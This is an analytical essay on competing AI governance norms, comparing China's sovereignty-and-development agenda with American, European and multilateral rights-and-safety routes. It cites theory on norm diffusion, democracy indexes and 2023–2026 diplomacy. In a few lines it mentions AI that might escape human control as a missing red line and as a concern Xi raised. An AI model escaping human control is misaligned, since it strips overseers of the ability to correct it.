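# Whether liberal democracies or non-liberal states will shape the norms of AI development

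## What normative influence is, and which states are being compared

Governments disagree about how companies and states should develop and control artificial intelligence (AI), and many try to persuade other governments to adopt their views. The competing ideas fall roughly into two sets. Rights-and-safety norms prioritize individual rights and the control of AI's risks, while sovereignty-and-development norms prioritize wider access to the technology and each government's freedom to choose its own rules. Many governments hold some of both. The question is whether liberal democracies or non-liberal states, above all China, will have more influence over the norms that others accept.

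A norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or developers ought to behave, whether or not it is law. Normative influence is one state's success in getting others to accept a norm they would not otherwise have accepted. That last condition is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to check.

Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a rule that sets a fixed capability threshold soon goes out of date. Few companies build these models. The governments with authority over those companies can regulate frontier AI directly, while other governments mostly have to persuade or bargain.

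An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Once a developer has published them, users abroad can run the model on their own machines, alter it and ignore the developer's later policies. A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can cut off a customer or change the terms for everybody.

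Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, thousands of which sit in each data centre. Because chips are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones, governments can restrict them more easily than software or ideas. They do so through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring a technology abroad, usually enforced through licences.

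### Proposing a norm, signing it and following it

Political scientists generally define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). Nobody can observe a sense of what is appropriate, but people who feel bound by a norm justify themselves when they break it. For example, when the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore distinguish the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour.

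A government can propose an AI norm, get other states to sign up to it, and change what those states do. Commentators often conflate these three achievements. Proposing a norm is easy, and governments have many places to do it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts that within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 seated executives of frontier AI companies with its leaders at Évian and the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva. Getting signatures is harder, though often not much harder. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and it bound none of them to any particular law.

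Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, reviews research which found that countries tend to strengthen labour rights when they trade heavily with partners that already protect them. The effect was stronger on laws than on their implementation. Counting signatories or statutes will therefore probably overstate a state's influence over AI.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong or that a new one is obligatory. Their model case is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker whose campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and that organisation's own agenda often shapes the norm. If they win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second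 stage, a cascade, begins. Governments then adopt the norm without much pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to conform or want other governments to think well of them. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, but some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. From this and the campaign against land mines, Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively conclude that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. Today that would mean about 65 members of the United Nations. Which states adopt a norm also matters, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A ban on some dangerous kind of frontier development would accomplish little if the United States and China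 stayed out, even if a hundred other states signed. A norm about how police forces use facial recognition is different, because nearly every state has a police force and no two states could defeat the norm by staying out.

Most norms specific to AI are still emerging. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of global AI governance, identifies the lack of red lines as the main global deficit, especially for AI that might escape human control. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the emergence and consolidation of AI norms as a subject for future research.

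The life cycle describes how one norm gains ground, but in AI rival norms are competing for acceptance by the same governments. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that new norms spread more easily when they fit norms that states already hold. Sovereignty is among the most thoroughly internalised of these, so a government that defends its right to make its own AI rules appeals to a principle nearly everyone accepts. They also report the view that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people, and norms of equal legal opportunity, spread unusually well across cultures. That would favour at least part of the rights-and-safety agenda, so the theory alone does not show which norms will prevail.

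### Four ways a policy spreads

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, say diffusion occurs when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decisions. They and Gilardi group the ways a rule can spread between countries into coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Coercion means that a powerful state or organisation imposes a policy on a weaker party, by force or, more often, by attaching conditions to something that party needs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced American chips. The Trump administration abandoned it within months. If a country had tightened its controls on reselling chips to move up a tier, that would have been coercion in this sense.

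Under competition, governments adjust their rules to avoid losing investment or exports to economic rivals, without any rival demanding it. The Trump administration has sought to deregulate AI at the national level, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* traces this to a January 2025 executive order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership". If another government loosened its rules because it feared AI companies would leave for the United States, it would be responding to competition. Competitive pressure can also make rules stricter. When California tightened its emission standards, carmakers met them rather than lose the market, and then had a stake in stricter standards at home.

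A government learns from a policy elsewhere when it uses evidence of the policy's effects there to revise its estimate of what the policy would do at home. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, could supply such evidence. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) models the process within the European Union (EU) as one in which the law puts pressure on companies, the companies adjust their practices, and rule-makers receive information about the results. If a government outside the EU read those results and copied the successful parts, the policy would have spread by learning. Simmons and colleagues point out that nothing in the process guarantees that governments converge on the truth.

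States emulate when they adopt a policy more for its standing than for its results. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes the constructivist account, in which expert communities and international organisations define what a modern state is supposed to have. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge that began at the Vatican in 2020, promotes principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025) use the norm life cycle to analyse how these principles spread. A ministry would be emulating if it wrote them into a national strategy because respectable countries have them, with no evidence that they improve anything.

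Some of these routes are weaker forms of normative influence than others. Coercion and competition can change what a state does without changing what it thinks is right, in which case the state has little reason to continue the new behaviour once the pressure ends. But Finnemore and Sikkink note that repeated practice can become habit, and habit can become conviction, so a government might come to believe in a rule it first accepted to get chips.

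### Would the state have chosen the rule anyway?

The main difficulty in identifying influence is that when two governments adopt similar rules, observers assume that one must have followed the other. Social scientists call the opposite mistake, treating cases as independent when they are not, Galton's problem. It is named after the statistician Francis Galton, who objected to an 1889 comparison of marriage customs across many peoples because some of them might have taken their customs from a common source. Simmons and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that each government decided independently. To show influence, one therefore needs evidence that the adopting state would not have chosen the rule anyway.

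Suppose Country A, a liberal democracy, passes a law in March that requires public agencies to publish a register of the AI systems they use, and Country B, a non-liberal state, passes a very similar law in November. B's finance ministry had circulated its draft the previous year, after a faulty program stopped thousands of pension payments, and had modelled it on B's existing register of public contracts. B's officials had no contact with A's, and B stood to gain nothing from pleasing A. By this test, A did not influence B, because B would have passed its law without A. B did not influence A either, since A had its own scandal and its own reasons. The two countries had the same problem and found the same fairly obvious solution.

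If B's law instead included a reporting category that makes sense only under A's constitution, that would be hard to explain without copying. Gilardi reports that Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so faithfully that its own law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on the Mexican list.

Similarities between AI registers are seldom clear evidence that one government influenced another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) treats clusters of similar registers only as exploratory signs of diffusion, because agencies everywhere face similar administrative problems and have a limited vocabulary for describing AI systems. The same caution applies to American state laws. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the laws of three states together move American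 regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act, but this resemblance doesn't show whether legislators were following the EU.

The evidence needed depends on how a policy is thought to have spread. To show coercion, Simmons and colleagues require a named coercer that wanted the policy, a channel through which it applied pressure, and adopters that depended on the coercer. If the policy spread through competition, countries should be responding to what their particular rivals do, and if it spread through learning, adoption should rise more after visible success than after failure. Emulation is harder to identify because it is only weakly linked to any measure of success.

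### Which states are liberal?

In this comparison, a liberal democracy is a state with competitive elections, enforceable individual rights and courts that can bind the government. A non-liberal state lacks those features. Real countries can be hard to classify this way.

The American philosopher John Rawls drew an influential line between liberal and non-liberal societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which asks how the former should treat the latter. His liberal peoples have constitutional government and offer fair terms of cooperation to peoples who will do the same. Decent hierarchical peoples may let a religion or similar doctrine shape their institutions, and their citizens take part in politics through groups rather than by one person, one vote. They still respect a short list of human rights, including life, liberty and some freedom of conscience. Outlaw states refuse to follow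 the law of peoples, for instance by waging aggressive war or violating those basic rights. Rawls thought liberal peoples should tolerate decent peoples as equals but need not tolerate outlaw states.

Rawls also had the liberal peoples agree on the principles first. Kreide (2002) observes in *John Rawls on International Justice* that the decent peoples join in a second session, where they add nothing and comply. This arrangement is a premise of Rawls's moral argument, and we cannot assume it when forecasting who will write AI norms.

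Rawls's scheme also does not list which states belong in each category. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, looked for actual decent societies and found three: Oman, Qatar and Singapore. Her result depended on how much political participation and respect for human rights she required, which Rawls leaves open. Kreide complains that Rawls gives citizens a "substantial political role" without explaining what it could mean where free elections are not allowed. Calling a state "decent" or "outlaw" is itself a judgement of it, and readers could classify China differently depending on whether they emphasise consultation inside the ruling party or its treatment of dissidents and minorities.

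An empirical index at least has published criteria. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks experts, typically five or more per indicator, to score countries on matters such as censorship and judicial independence. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to sort states into four types. The table shows where it places the states that matter most here, as of the end of 2025.

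| Type | Main criteria | States |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; legislature and courts constrain the executive; civil liberties and equality before the law | 17 EU members, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | United States, Brazil, 9 EU members including Poland |
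| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | India, Russia, Kazakhstan, Hungary |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |

Rawls's categories and V-Dem's do not measure the same thing. V-Dem classifies Oman and Qatar, two of Förster's three decent societies, as closed autocracies, the same category as China.

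V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than fifty years. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in the American series since 1789. The plausible range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, and Nord and colleagues mark both the United States and Brazil as cases that might belong one category higher. The decline came mainly in constraints on the executive, the rule of law and free expression. V-Dem scores elections only in years when they are held, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. On the looser definition given above, the United States is still a liberal democracy, though no longer a clear example, because it has competitive elections and courts that can bind the government.

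India is the other hard case, and its large population makes its classification important. Democracy indexes use different questions and different respondents. The Pew Research Center explains that Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties, while the Economist Intelligence Unit also counts participation and political culture. The Economist Intelligence Unit has long classified India as a "flawed democracy", while V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy. Whether India is counted as a democracy can change any conclusion about whether democracies are winning or losing the argument over AI.

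A state's regime type does not determine its AI policy. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes China as combining strong state control with private companies that serve state objectives, but it also finds the American federal government moving away from a market-driven approach and towards asserting more state influence. Regime type does not determine diplomatic alignment either. Some democracies have joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, and some non-democracies have joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

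## The case that China and other non-liberal states will shape the norms

Some people who expect non-liberal states to shape AI norms welcome this, and others want to prevent it. China's government and its supporters argue that its proposals would give poorer countries a fairer share of the technology. Several Western analysts think the same proposals would spread state control over information. Both groups predict roughly that governments will move towards norms that emphasise sovereignty and development, and that China will be a large part of the reason.

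### What China asks of other states

China's position appears in four main texts. The earliest is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), which President Xi Jinping proposed. It calls on countries that supply AI abroad to obey the buyer's laws, and opposes using AI to intervene in another country's "internal affairs, social systems and social order". China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size, strength or social system, which puts a one-party state on the same footing as a democracy. It also objects to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", phrases that fit American export controls without naming them. China wants developers to share AI on open-source terms, and supports talks at the United Nations (UN) about an international institution to govern AI.

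Much of the rest could have come from a Western government. China endorses privacy, non-discrimination, risk-based testing and permanent human control of AI, and lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. But it asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so each government would decide for itself what these commitments require.

The second text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points. Just Security notes that it was released through the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, not directly by the Chinese government. The plan calls on governments to build data centres and clean power, share data lawfully across borders, use reliable AI in public services and assess its safety regularly. It names the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and supports a role for established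 international standards organisations. It also calls on leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would presumably let one country accept another's test results. The plan contains no deadlines, budgets or penalties.

At the same conference a year later, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, asked countries to encourage open source, keep AI under human control, protect cultural diversity, build a global framework by consensus with an important role for the UN, and oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This time he also made specific promises: 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, AI centres run with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

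Xi also spoke about safety. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, China specialist Rebecca Arcesati says the speech contains his first known mention of the danger of losing control of AI specifically. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, suggests that China has more reason to address such fears now that its models are approaching the frontier. China may therefore compete for influence over safety norms too, although neither writer is sure that action will follow.

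The fourth text is *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper that China submitted in July to a new UN body on cyber security. In it, China asks states to respect one another's "digital sovereignty". It says each country may choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, and "No country should be forced to take sides." China adds that private companies should not take over governing from states, and that small groups of countries should not take it over from the international community.

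In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented digital sovereignty as the next important principle after "cyber sovereignty", China's older claim that each state may govern the internet within its borders. Ambassador Jia Guide, speaking in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to the ministry's *Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). This definition suits Chinese exporters. It should also appeal to more governments than cyber sovereignty, which appeals most to those that want to censor, because plenty of democracies want to buy Chinese technology without American punishment.

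### Why a government without AI capacity might agree

According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. For a country with no large data centre and few AI engineers, rules on testing frontier models would mostly concern companies abroad, whereas cheap models and trained staff would be useful immediately.

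Many governments seem to reason this way. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In September 2025, China had warned at the UN against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025) recounts that Iraq, speaking for the G77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China, then pressed for action on gaps in infrastructure and skills.

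Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026), two Russian scholars writing for a think tank run by the state newspaper China Daily, make the case in China's favor at more length in *Conflicting views*. They contrast China's approach with the American Genesis Mission, which combines national laboratory data with private computing power for trusted researchers. They argue that the American approach ties advanced AI to alliances and restricts who may use it, whereas China treats AI as a public good and wants more countries to take part. They exaggerate the contrast, because Chinese companies also sell AI for profit. Still, their argument has force, because a government has more reason to accept a rule it helped write than one that a few rich countries wrote without it.

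Li (2026), in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, reports that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General praised China's contribution at the Shanghai conference and expressed confidence in WAICO. Guests at an opening ceremony usually praise the host, so this is weak evidence of what they would accept in a negotiation.

### The warning from China's critics

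Critics begin with China's domestic rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese security standard, TC260-003, that requires developers to sample 4,000 items from a source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. Because developers filter the data before training, removing a finished model's safeguards doesn't remove all the political content. Wong and Fedasiuk say that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the army's crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests on 4 June 1989 and repeat official positions on Taiwan. In a Lawfare article, *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) ranked six jurisdictions by how well their policies protect free expression in AI, placing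 the United States first and China last.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) argues that China used to export equipment and the standards that came with it, and now also tries to change international norms. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia co-chair a group of eighty countries and UN entities that promotes AI capacity-building, and China is also active in technical standards bodies. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017.

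The American government has given up some of its means of persuasion. Basu reports that the Trump administration cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy. It also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills.

All this is evidence that China restricts AI at home, wants influence abroad and faces less American opposition than before. The critics infer that other countries will adopt its restrictions. Wong and Fedasiuk explain most clearly how that could happen. A ministry buys inexpensive Chinese equipment, takes advice from Chinese consultants and then copies Chinese regulation because it already fits the products. American companies would have to build a separate version for that country, censor their models or leave the market, as Google left mainland China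 in 2010. But Wong and Fedasiuk say only that countries "may be more likely" to adopt such rules. Although they mention joint AI standards that China has announced with Laos and Cambodia, they name no foreign government that audits training data the way TC260-003 requires.

Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members before UN negotiations. This forecast is plausible, but he could not yet have observed this happening in May 2026. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, raises a similar concern that Chinese political restrictions will affect AI systems elsewhere.

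Some of the best reasons to doubt that China will shape the norms come from its critics. Basu concedes that developing countries have not accepted China's vision wholesale, and that internet controls have spread worldwide mainly because of domestic politics. He also wrote that these countries had not backed the institutions China proposed, which has been out of date since 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in July. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive". *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), a warning in The Strategist, published by the Australian security think tank ASPI, cites a treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries took it up, and even some that wanted binding rules in space did not support it.

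Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama complain that democracies are also drifting towards restrictive rules. They cite the EU's vague duties to prevent harm to society, American state laws on political deepfakes and Brazil's temporary block on the platform X in 2024. China might welcome these measures, but the governments adopted them without its prompting.

### The argument in premises

China's supporters and critics mostly rely on the same argument:

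1. Most states want access to AI before they want restrictions on it.
2. China offers access without political conditions.
3. The United States declines to negotiate global rules.
4. Therefore, AI norms will drift towards sovereignty.

The claim that states want access first is fairly well supported, but those states can still want restrictions. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary of the Geneva dialogue, the co-chairs found that governments and other participants were converging on human rights and the protection of children as well as on capacity. Basu also finds that many developing countries see value in liberal norms and human rights safeguards.

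The claim about the United States is stronger. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance (NYU's Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China, by contrast, accepts international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

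The American government does still negotiate. That same week, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held an AI dialogue. Washington also has a rival offer for other countries. At the June 2026 Pax Silica summit, the American official Jacob Helberg urged them to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he contrasted this with digital sovereignty, which he took to mean controlling the whole supply chain at home. Jia had defined digital sovereignty as freedom to choose a supplier, so the two men meant different things by the term. Both governments are nevertheless telling other countries that they need not submit to rules made elsewhere, so if norms drift towards national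 discretion, the United States will have helped to cause it.

The weakest premise is that China offers access without political conditions. The official offer is small, since 5,000 training places over five years come to fewer than eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and suggested that China had helped countries more by releasing open-weight models. Those releases may not continue. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes speculation that training costs and the danger of misuse will push Chinese companies towards closed models, though she thinks Xi isn't ready to abandon open source.

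The offer is also political, because a government that adopts a Chinese model gets whatever effects the censors' rules had on the model's training. And China's respect for other countries' choices has limits. Taiwan is building its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones, and Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine China supporting that project.

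A defender of the argument can reply that China only has to make a better offer than its competitors. Access to American models also comes with conditions, which can change suddenly. Brookings' participants said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models, after the American government held up the release of one called Fable 5. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded. A Chinese model's evasive answers about Tiananmen Square will also matter little to a hospital that uses it to summarise patient records. This reply explains well why governments might choose Chinese technology, but it doesn't show that they would then change their minds about what is right.

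The drift toward sovereignty doesn't by itself show that China is shaping the norms, because it could happen without China's influence. CSIS found that many governments independently stressed sovereignty when the UN set up the Global Dialogue. China's supporters could answer that it turns a vague preference into an agreed text, as it did with the 2024 resolution, and attaches more specific ideas to it, such as that states should rank above private companies in governance and that export controls "overstretch" national security. If governments that had shown no interest in these ideas began to use China's wording for them, that would be much better evidence of influence than another general endorsement of sovereignty.

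### Do Russia and the Gulf states add anything?

So far Russia mainly supports positions that China has already taken. It is a founding signatory of WAICO, and Khodachek and Leksyutina praise China's proposals without offering a Russian alternative. Russia's support gives China another vote and the backing of a permanent member of the Security Council. The failed space treaty suggests that even together, the two countries cannot make other states follow them.

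The Gulf states are more independent. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has sought to act as a convener, and in 2025 its telecommunications regulator and France's AI envoy jointly chaired a UN-backed meeting on AI governance. The wider summit drew participants from around 170 countries, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). A UAE minister also backed the UN's Global Dialogue at its launch that September (Al Jundi, *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance*). Chairing a meeting gives a government some control over its agenda and written conclusions. But the UAE shared that control with France, a liberal democracy, and either camp could accept its call for "responsible and inclusive" AI governance.

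## The case that liberal democracies will shape the norms

People who expect liberal democracies to shape AI norms expect this to happen in different ways. American officials rely on technological leadership, expecting whoever builds the best models and chips to set the terms on which others use them. European officials rely on their market, which foreign companies can enter only by obeying European law. Many diplomats rely on agreement among like-minded states, which write principles that other governments later adopt. Any of these approaches could succeed while the others fail, and the success of one could make another harder.

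### The American route: build the technology, set the terms

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration predicts that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It therefore wants to sell American AI, including chips, models, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. It warns that these countries will buy from America's rivals if the United States doesn't meet their demand. The administration also wants the United States to have leading open-weight models "founded on American values", because such models could become the global standard in parts of business and research.

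A product could spread a norm. A ministry abroad might build its services on an American model and accept the developer's usage policy, which forbids certain applications. Its staff get used to a model that American engineers trained to discuss politics fairly freely. Replacing the model becomes expensive, so the ministry keeps to the terms even when it dislikes one of them. This influence works partly through habit and partly through coercion, which the White House openly proposes to use on allies. If they sell adversaries the technology that Washington restricts, it would respond with tariffs and with a rule that extends American export law to certain goods made abroad.

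Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, made a similar case to Congress in February 2026. New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* quotes him asking who will control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". Helberg offered partners supply-chain security through Pax Silica and American products through an export programme, and summed up the policy as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation". He also noted that Pax Silica countries' economies were growing at 4.7% on average, against 1.5% for the G7. The comparison is poor evidence for any AI policy, because Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both groups and economies grow for many reasons.

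This route works only if the American lead is large enough for buyers to accept unwelcome terms, and if they trust that the supply will continue. A good enough rival product would let buyers refuse those terms, and the American government has itself damaged their trust. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* reports that on June 21, 2026, the government used export-control powers to make the American company Anthropic block access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the government lifted the controls within weeks, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access at its discretion. OpenAI also had to stagger the release of its GPT 5.6 model because of government concerns.

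Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the AI company Cohere, said governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere wants to sell those governments alternatives, so he has an interest in saying this, but their strategy is a sensible response to a supplier that might cut them off.

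Even if the American route works, it is not obvious which values it would spread. The White House called for revising the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. A foreign agency that copied the guide before such a revision would adopt different norms from one that copied it afterwards. The route would export the preferences of whichever administration is in office, and some of the intended customers, such as the UAE, are not democracies.

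### The European route: sell here, obey here

The European Union has few frontier developers but about 450 million consumers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market. It also covers some companies based elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. Fines for the worst violations can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules can spread abroad when a company finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its product. The company then has a stake in a similar rule at home, as carmakers did after adapting to California's emission standards. Bradford thinks the effect occurs when the market is large, the regulator is competent, the rules are strict, the people the rules protect can't easily move elsewhere, and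 the company can't cheaply split its product by region.

AI only partly meets the last condition. Developers don't want to train a frontier model twice, so a European rule about how they test or document a model during training could well affect users everywhere. The effects of deployment rules are much easier to confine to Europe, because a developer can switch off a feature for European customers or withhold the model altogether. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Foreign legislatures could still copy the Act even if companies limit its effects to Europe.

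Bradford's theory is mostly about companies and does not really cover a further difficulty, which is that a company's own government can restrict its sales abroad. The EU's leverage comes from companies that want European customers. In July 2026, though, the European Commission was asking for access to Mythos, which the American government had restricted. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios. The Commission can hold to that position and still lose leverage, because threatening to shut a company out of the European market means little when Washington has already stopped it from selling there.

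The European route works only if companies want European customers more than Europeans need their models, and if other governments let those companies sell to Europe. It would also fail if the EU weakened the law to get access or investment.

### The club route: agree first, invite others later

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI. Forty-two governments, including a few non-members, agreed that AI should be transparent, secure and respectful of human rights and democratic values, and that the people running it should be accountable. A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

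This is about the best evidence for the club route. Liberal democracies wrote most of a text, and powerful non-liberal states accepted a version of it within weeks. But it is unclear whether those states accepted anything they would otherwise have refused. That same June, an expert committee of the Chinese government published its own AI principles, which also called for fairness, privacy, security and shared responsibility. The G20's text was not binding, and each government could decide what the words meant.

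The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies that follow the code test for risks before and after release, share information about incidents and help users recognise AI-generated content. Japan then gathered about fifty countries into a "Friends Group" that supports the process, and since 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on how they apply the code. These reports give outsiders claims to check, but companies can choose not to report.

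The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, went further and wrote a treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 to European and non-European states. The Biden administration, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Governments that ratify must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights. For private companies, governments can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or deal with the risks in some other way.

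The clubs face a trade-off, because a more demanding text changes more but drives governments away. The route works if outsiders can see the benefits of members' compliance and want the standing that comes with joining. It fails if the most important member, the United States, loses interest, which may be happening. In its Action Plan, the White House complains that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 have promoted "burdensome regulations", vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas at odds with American values, or surveillance standards influenced by Chinese companies. It still supports cooperation among like-minded nations, but a code for frontier developers would lose most of its force if the American government told its own companies to ignore it.

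### What if the democracies want to spread different things?

If all three routes worked, the United States would be telling other governments to avoid binding AI rules while the European Union told them to adopt some. This disagreement is the most serious objection to the idea that liberal democracies will shape the norms, because it would remain even if they kept every advantage in technology, wealth and diplomacy.

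Opposition to onerous AI regulation has become something like a doctrine in the United States. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance argued that such regulation would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology. The Action Plan extended this argument from domestic policy to international bodies. A year after Paris, Helberg told Congress that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", a critical but fair description of the Brussels effect. President Trump repeated what was by then settled policy when he rejected global control of AI at the UN in September 2026.

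The doctrine still allows many rules. In the same plan, the White House asks federal agencies to evaluate frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, calls for tighter export controls, and proposes that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Elif Davutoğlu, a lecturer in Ankara, calls this approach "technonationalism" and complains that it contains little on ethical risks beyond national security. That seems about right, since the administration accepts rules against threats to American security and objects mainly to rules that concern social harms or that foreigners would write.

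European governments believe that people need legal protection against companies as well as the state, and that voluntary promises aren't enough. The EU and several European governments still joined Pax Silica, an agreement about minerals and chips, in the summer of 2026, even though the US administration was rejecting their AI rules and restricting their access to the best American models. The agreement doesn't commit its members to a view about facial recognition or model testing.

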